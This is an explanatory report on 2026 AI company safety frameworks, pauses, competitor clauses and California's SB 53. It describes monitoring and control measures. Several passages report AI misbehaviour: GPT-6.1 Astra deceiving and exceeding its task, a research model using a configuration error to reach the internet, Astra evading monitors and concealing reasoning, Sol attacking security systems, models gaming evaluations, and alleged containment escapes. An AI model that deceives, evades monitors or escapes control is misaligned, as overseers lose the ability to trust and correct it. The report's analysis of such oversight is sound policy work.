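OpenAI had planned to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

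Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within the limits of its task, and the other measured whether it reported its own actions accurately.

These tests measure a model's behaviour, while capability thresholds concern what it is able to do. The decision was therefore not a direct result of a high rating, though the rating may have contributed. OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's cyber abilities could do serious damage even without a malicious user, and that such models had to meet "a very high standard for alignment" (making a model behave as its developers intend). Disobedience that a company might tolerate in a model that writes poor code is much more dangerous in one that can break into well-protected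 systems.

The cancellation came during a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is some evidence that the monitoring was worth paying for, but it also shows that the summer's security work had left a gap that a model could exploit.

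In November, OpenAI described its stricter requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review at each step from research to employee use to public release. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models look for ways out. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company said requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

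Some of OpenAI's plans go further than these requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for the practice, so it has not yet bound itself to such a rule.

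The cancellation of the planned launch kept OpenAI out of the market only briefly. In November, it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also rated Critical in cybersecurity.

### Did the rules constrain OpenAI?

OpenAI delayed research, used computing power for monitoring and withheld functions that customers wanted. Arguably, it made these sacrifices only because its rules required them. Critics could reply that OpenAI wrote the rules, rated the model and then decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

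The formal procedure supports the critics' view. According to OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, and a committee of the company's board oversees the leadership's final decisions. Nobody outside the company had to approve Astra before its release. Regulators could have intervened, but the framework does not require OpenAI to wait for them before a release.

The gap of only two days between the confirmed rating and the release is weak evidence against OpenAI, because the company had been preparing stronger safeguards since at least August 7. A more serious concern is that it announced the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same document, so outsiders had no chance to examine the evidence for the rating before OpenAI decided how to respond.

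The public record also doesn't clearly show whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls during August, and restarted the large run four days before confirming the rating. It kept the promise if the new controls were already adequate, but otherwise it should have stopped more work for longer. OpenAI also judges whether the controls were adequate.

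Monitoring is an example of why this judgement matters. OpenAI admitted at release that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade the internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in seemingly unrelated text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade detection. Even so, OpenAI released its most capable model yet while one of its main safeguards was becoming less reliable.

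OpenAI considered this acceptable largely because Astra seemed better behaved. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many warnings as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

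This is useful evidence, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that good behaviour in one version does not guarantee it in the next. A cautious outside reviewer might still have approved Astra, perhaps with more conditions, but OpenAI's process gave no outside reviewer a veto.

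The best evidence against the critics' view is that OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result it did not want. A company that always found its own safeguards sufficient would have released the model on schedule, perhaps after adding some monitoring and calling the remaining risk acceptable.

But the company had other reasons to be careful. It could have lost customers and faced tougher regulation after another serious incident so soon after the first. A model that misreports its own actions is also a worse product. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a broader industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. So it is impossible to say how much of the restraint came from the rules rather than the circumstances.

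OpenAI's restraint was also limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim also rests on the company's own judgement.

The rules probably changed what OpenAI spent and how it released Astra. They gave its safety staff grounds to demand stronger protection and publicly committed the company to a standard that critics could cite, but the people with the most to gain from a release still made the final decision.

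### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Astra is one model from one company, and most of the evidence about it comes from OpenAI. Two larger studies compared many companies by the same criteria. They measured different things:

| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there public evidence that the company kept its promises? | How much does the framework commit the company to? |
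| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, scored yes or no | 65, with different weights |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Typical score | Average of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The first is Wang and colleagues' study of the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

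Each of the study's 30 indicators is a specific action drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues searched the companies' own publications by hand and with an AI search tool, and gave a company one point for each action its documents showed it had taken.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging only 17%. They could earn points for describing their cybersecurity practices, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the weights to staff who needed it. Eleven companies earned no points, including Meta, a leading developer that scored at least 60% overall. Some of the others, such as Adobe, may have had less to protect. Wang and colleagues noted that the same commitments applied to companies with very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models.

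Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero and still have kept its promise. OpenAI's high score is equally limited evidence, because suitable documents do not show that its measures worked. The study also ended before any of the precautionary ratings in biology and cybersecurity, so it cannot show how companies behave when a rating becomes burdensome.

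The results show that companies can make promises that are too vague to check. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and require companies to publish it. For example, six months after signing, each company could report what it had done about each commitment and whether it had changed anything as a result.

### How much do safety frameworks promise?

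The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the documents themselves against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

By this standard, Anthropic's framework scored highest, with about a third of the available marks. Some low scores were to be expected, because AI risk management is new and the other industries have had decades to develop theirs. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without developing new practices.

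The gap was widest in governance, which matters most for a case like Astra. The best practices available would have earned 75%, but the median company scored 20%. One criterion was whether a company had a senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors. In other high-risk industries, risk executives and internal auditors can object when commercial pressure threatens to override a safety decision.

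The wording of the frameworks also makes broken promises hard to identify. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that has committed only to "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking any rule. If it had committed to pausing under certain conditions, outsiders could at least ask whether those conditions applied and whether it paused. The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, so a company can comply with its current rules while doing less than it once promised.

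The researchers warned that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company with a detailed framework might ignore it under pressure, while a company with a vague one might take careful precautions in private. The scores are also partly subjective, and they measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Since the study, Anthropic has replaced its policy with a new version, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its own, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

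Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. A company does not have to let anyone inspect how it keeps a voluntary promise. Outside testers can help, but they normally see only the models and documents the company gives them. Testing before release has also become less reliable, so a company can follow its procedures honestly and still miss a dangerous ability.

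Few breaches have been proven, but without outside checks, we can't safely conclude that developers usually keep their rules. Lawsuits may eventually reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records, which neither study could do. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state also accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). These are allegations, and an escape would not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its framework.

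## Does self-imposed strictness survive competition?

A company can become less strict without breaking its own rules, because it can rewrite them. A rival that meets only the legal minimum can spend much less on safety and release its models sooner, which gives the company a reason to loosen its rules.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar models, and each has to decide whether to be strict or loose about safeguards. Each starts with 10 units of profit, and the following invented figures then apply:

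- Strict safeguards cost a company 3 units.
- If only one company is loose, it releases its models sooner and takes 2 units of business from the other.
- Each loose company makes an accident more likely. An accident would damage the whole industry, so this costs both companies 4 units on average.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
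| **A is loose** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would rather both be strict, and get 7 units each, than both relax and get 2. But if B is strict, A gets 8 units instead of 7 by relaxing, and if B relaxes, A gets 2 instead of 1 by relaxing too. A gains one unit by relaxing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore relax and end up with 2 units each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

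If A relaxes, it saves 3 units on safeguards and gains 2 units of business but loses 4 units to the extra risk, for a net gain of 1 unit. A ignores the damage it does to B. The table leaves out harm to the public, so the result if both companies relax would be worse than the table shows.

The result changes if A's model is so much better than B's that customers will stay with A even if it releases more slowly. Relaxing then wins A no business, and it saves A 3 units but loses it 4, so A stays strict whatever B does. B might still relax to catch up, and once staying strict would lose A more than one unit of business, A is better off relaxing too.

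Customers can also change the result without preferring the strict company. They only have to reduce the business that a loose company can win from 2 units to less than 1. If they instead moved 2 units of business to the strict company, a company that relaxed alone would end up 3 units worse off.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes such rewards are already strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the process a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

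This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. It has some support, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But a framework is much easier to copy than a long delay. Amodei also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because staying ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

Real companies also compete over many releases. If A and B each promise to be strict for as long as the other is, a company that relaxes gains 1 unit now and loses 5 in every later round. That could keep both strict, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Some developers have written this kind of promise into a competitor clause, which makes a company's requirements depend on what its rivals do.

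### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and does not have safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, but only if it meets three conditions:

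- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack, and 95 of them would switch to an unprotected rival if OpenAI blocked them. OpenAI's safeguards would then stop only five. This reasoning assumes the two models are equally capable. If OpenAI's is better, the 95 who switch would do less damage than they would have with OpenAI's, so the safeguards are still worth having.

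OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous model. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed one, although OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm an unreleased model's safeguards.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision.

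Google DeepMind says in its own framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers match them. This is truer of some safeguards than of others. If four companies protect their model weights and a fifth does not, a thief can steal from the fifth. But a system that stops a company's own agents from breaking into other people's computers is useful whatever the company's rivals do. Competition is therefore a better excuse for weakening safeguards against misuse and theft than for weakening control over a company's own models.

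### How two careful companies could both become less strict

OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than a careless rival may not be a firm lower limit if the rival has the same clause, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other.

Suppose both companies start at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how protective their safeguards are. If each knew the other's score, neither could use the clause. But companies keep some of their safeguards secret, so suppose each underestimates the other by 10 points and aims to stay 2 points ahead.

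1. A thinks B is at 70, so it lowers its own safeguards to 72.
2. B thinks A is at 62, so it lowers its own to 64.
3. A thinks B is at 54 and goes down to 56.
4. B thinks A is at 46 and goes down to 48.

Both companies have tried in good faith to remain the more careful one. Their scores keep falling because each underestimates the other by more than the margin it keeps. If each underestimated the other by 2 points or less, neither would have reason to lower its safeguards. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts and share information is therefore the most important protection in the clause.

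The condition about overall risk might not prevent the decline, because each reduction could be too small to increase the risk meaningfully even if all of them together would. The decline could also happen in one step if a third company with no such clause released a comparable model with safeguards at 40, since A and B could then both argue for lowering theirs to just above 40. OpenAI's clause also has no rule for restoring safeguards if the careless rival later improves.

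### What Anthropic used to promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped its best-known promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

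According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rival's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic's own contribution to that risk had to be small. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

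### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if its rivals were careless, but now starts with more modest ones and promises stronger measures only if its rivals take them too or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic moved protection against state hackers, at roughly RAND's level 4, to the recommendations. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

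In return, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. Besides its regular risk reports, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must use the risk report to compare its safeguards with theirs and to describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

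Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in an appendix:

| Situation | Evidence required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until then |
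| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating research, so neither promise to delay applies to less advanced models. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the table has arisen.

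The table leaves out the hardest situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. In the two-company game, this situation is where companies are most tempted to relax and where the public would benefit most from a firm commitment.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring its old commitment to pause. In April it clarified that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in such cases. Another revision let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing a completely unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed one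 to at least 200 employees, but it also required itself to disclose publicly when it redacts a report. Version 3.4 was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026).

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and more responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

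In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed the slow progress of government. It had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would be ready to coordinate the strictest safeguards. Instead, policymakers had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to achieve some of those safeguards alone. RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

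GovAI also notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. When a company rates its own models, severe consequences for a high rating can make the company look strict while encouraging it to give lower ratings.

The argument about falling behind is plausible, but it depends on what rivals would do. A pause by a leading company would be a credible sign that it considered the danger serious, and GovAI thinks this could have helped solve the coordination problem. Anthropic assumed instead that others would carry on. The argument also weakens as a company behaves more like the rivals it is trying to stay ahead of, because its lead then brings less benefit.

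### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic did promise to pause under certain conditions, and that people had relied on the promise. He quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and cited the text in which "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to this commitment.

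Critics also see a pattern in how Anthropic has handled its commitments. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic abandoned that idea, its supporters pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead.

Hubinger has replied that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that they would never move. The policy did say that Anthropic could revise it. Defenders can also point to the exception for careless rivals, from which GovAI concludes that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in version 3.0.

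These replies don't fully answer the charge. The old exception applied when another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to do so. Keeping existing safeguards is also different from keeping a promise about future models. And Anthropic had already narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model.

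So Anthropic did break a promise, at least as many people reasonably understood it, and GovAI notes that the company had not corrected that impression. Habryka himself calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. GovAI also reacted negatively at first, especially to the loss of the pause commitment. It eventually concluded that admitting the limits openly was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow, or using the exception and then having to argue that the added risk was small.

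The change may still have made it harder for other companies to be strict. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken those frameworks without publishing more to compensate. Companies that might have matched a promise to pause also have less reason to trust the next such promise.

### Companies that became stricter anyway

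If competition always wore away voluntary rules, companies would have become steadily looser during 2026. Several did the opposite.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

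thezvi had written in April that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks may not be long enough to count, but Anthropic says it could extend the delay in January. The decision shows that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. It does not show what Anthropic would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

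The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is evidence against the idea that a delay always lowers a company's share price, but it is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and there were also rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The same announcement shows how much competition still limits what one company will do alone. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of what he proposed for everyone.

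OpenAI's slowdown in August is stronger evidence that a leading company will accept real disadvantages while its rivals continue, although its recent security incident gave it an unusual reason for caution.

Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in April, but its new Tracked Capability Levels are probably much less of a burden than a pause would be. The levels mainly help the company spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

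More unusually, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

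Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Leaving dangerous material out of the training is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model once its weights are public, though someone with enough skill could still train the model on the missing material. Leaving it out does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's position, perhaps because few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers. In early December the model led a general ranking of models with public weights, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Although Moonshot was stricter than it had to be, it still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

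### Which commitments have lasted

The commitments that have lasted are mostly those whose cost a company can predict or limit:

| Kind of commitment | Example | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping safeguards that already exist | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | In place since May 2025 |
| Publishing tests and risk assessments | Anthropic's risk reports | Expanded in 2026 |
| Working towards public goals that are not binding | Anthropic's roadmap | Met at least one goal early |
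| Pausing for a short time, case by case | OpenAI in August, Anthropic in November | Both companies accepted delays |
| Reaching a very high level of security alone | Anthropic's protection against state hackers | Now only a recommendation |
| Stopping for as long as necessary, whatever rivals do | Anthropic's old pause commitment | Withdrawn before Anthropic ever paused under it |

Anthropic said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost. In the game, this is like reducing the burden of strictness from 3 units to less than 2, so a company no longer gains by relaxing, even if its rival is loose. A promise to stop for as long as necessary is different, because the company can't know in advance how long that will be or how far its rivals will get in the meantime.

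The roadmap's record is short but promising. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after building an automated system for the purpose. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for outsiders to ask for the evidence.

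OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is now the main surviving commitment of the kind Anthropic gave up. It does not depend on an outside regulator, and OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework that contains it.

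## What happens when the law makes a company's own rules binding?

Anthropic broke no law when it withdrew its promise to pause, because the promise was in a voluntary policy. But California can fine a large developer for breaking promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53, even though the company decides what to promise.

### How California enforces rules it did not write

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, but the state prescribes no safeguards. A company that promises in its framework to have two outside teams test every new model violates the law if it uses only one, while a rival that promises no outside tests can release a similar model without any.

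The attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer for four failures:

- not publishing or sending a required document;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, or about whether the company follows its framework;
- not following the framework.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

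The statute excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It makes no such exception for breaking the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own rule could still face a fine, though probably a small one. The statute also doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test and then sells the model for 60 days may have committed one violation or 60.

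A company that finds one of its rules inconvenient can change it without anyone's approval. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification, but the statute sets no standard for the justification. The company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change a few weeks later. The main restraint is that it must give its reasons in public, where employees, customers and legislators can object.

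The company also decides when some of its duties apply. For example, its framework must explain how it determines that an updated model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether an update required new evaluations under Google's voluntary framework, which calls for them after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had also done additional safety evaluations.

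### The same duty in New York and the EU

New York copied most of California's approach. The EU gives its regulator more power over what a company's framework contains.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Changes to the framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days |
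| Can the regulator reject the framework as too weak? | No | No | It can demand further measures |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Europe, a company that breaks its own framework loses its evidence that it complies with the AI Act, although the breach does not automatically violate the Act. The European Commission could then fine the company for failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The maximum fine would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

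A narrowly written framework therefore protects a company much better in California than in Europe, where the AI Office can ask why the framework is so narrow.

### The cost of an extra promise

Suppose a company is considering whether to promise that outsiders will test its safeguards before every release. The law doesn't require this, but the promise would earn the company trust worth $2 million a year if it were voluntary, or $2.5 million if it were legally binding. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

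The company releases four models a year. Each time, it has a 10% chance of failing to keep the promise, perhaps because the testers run late, so it expects 0.4 failures a year. Each failure costs $1 million in bad publicity. If the promise is binding, each failure also costs $1 million in legal fees and a fine of up to $1 million.

| Per year | Voluntary promise | Binding promise, $1 million fine | Binding promise, $10 million fine |
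|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the trust | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected cost of failures | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Net benefit | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | −$2.3 million |

The company's lawyers will recommend the voluntary document, even if everyone at the company intends to keep the promise. If the company could have only a binding document, it would still make the promise, because the net benefit would be $1.3 million.

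Higher fines encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum for what they must promise. If the fine were more than $4.25 million, the company would lose money by making the promise binding, so it would leave the promise out.

Vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. A lawyer who remembered this would now advise against putting such a precise number in a binding document.

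### The fine and the cost of delay

A fine of $1 million can affect what a company promises, but it is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. In spring 2026, Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If a two-week delay cost it only 1% of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $7.7 million, more than seven times the maximum fine for one violation. Some of that revenue might only be delayed, but some customers might switch to a rival and never come back.

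The fine alone would therefore rarely stop a company from deliberately breaking a promise to delay a release. A lawsuit would probably worry executives more, because it would bring bad publicity and could force the company to hand over internal records. But a company that plans ahead can avoid both the fine and the lawsuit by changing the rule before it releases the model. SB 53 is most likely to catch companies that broke a rule by accident or disagreed with outsiders about what it meant.

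### Why keep two documents?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. Both companies acknowledge that these documents differ from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements", and that the governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

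There are innocent reasons for this. The laws and the voluntary frameworks define harm differently and cover different risks, so a single document would need several definitions of the same terms. A voluntary policy may also be easier to revise.

The need for different definitions explains why the documents cover different risks, but not why the binding ones attach fewer fixed consequences to a high rating. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's compliance framework also leaves out the automatic halt to development.

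The argument about faster revision is weaker, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. Anthropic already does both for its voluntary policy.

Gallagher's explanation is that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". The documents are consistent with this, but also with the example above, in which a company means to keep its promise but doesn't want to be fined if it fails by accident. The public can't tell which motive is the real one, and the promise is equally hard to enforce in either case.

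When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause and explained why. If the promise had been in the binding document, SB 53 would have required roughly that, and Anthropic could have removed the promise just as quickly. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had broken the promise before removing it.

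### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding.

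In its complaint, The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards its framework requires against misbehaviour by such a model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI's system card partly supports the complaint. OpenAI had been monitoring employees' use of its coding models for five months, but the monitors reviewed the activity afterwards, so they could not stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document its framework uses to show that protections are sufficient.

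OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

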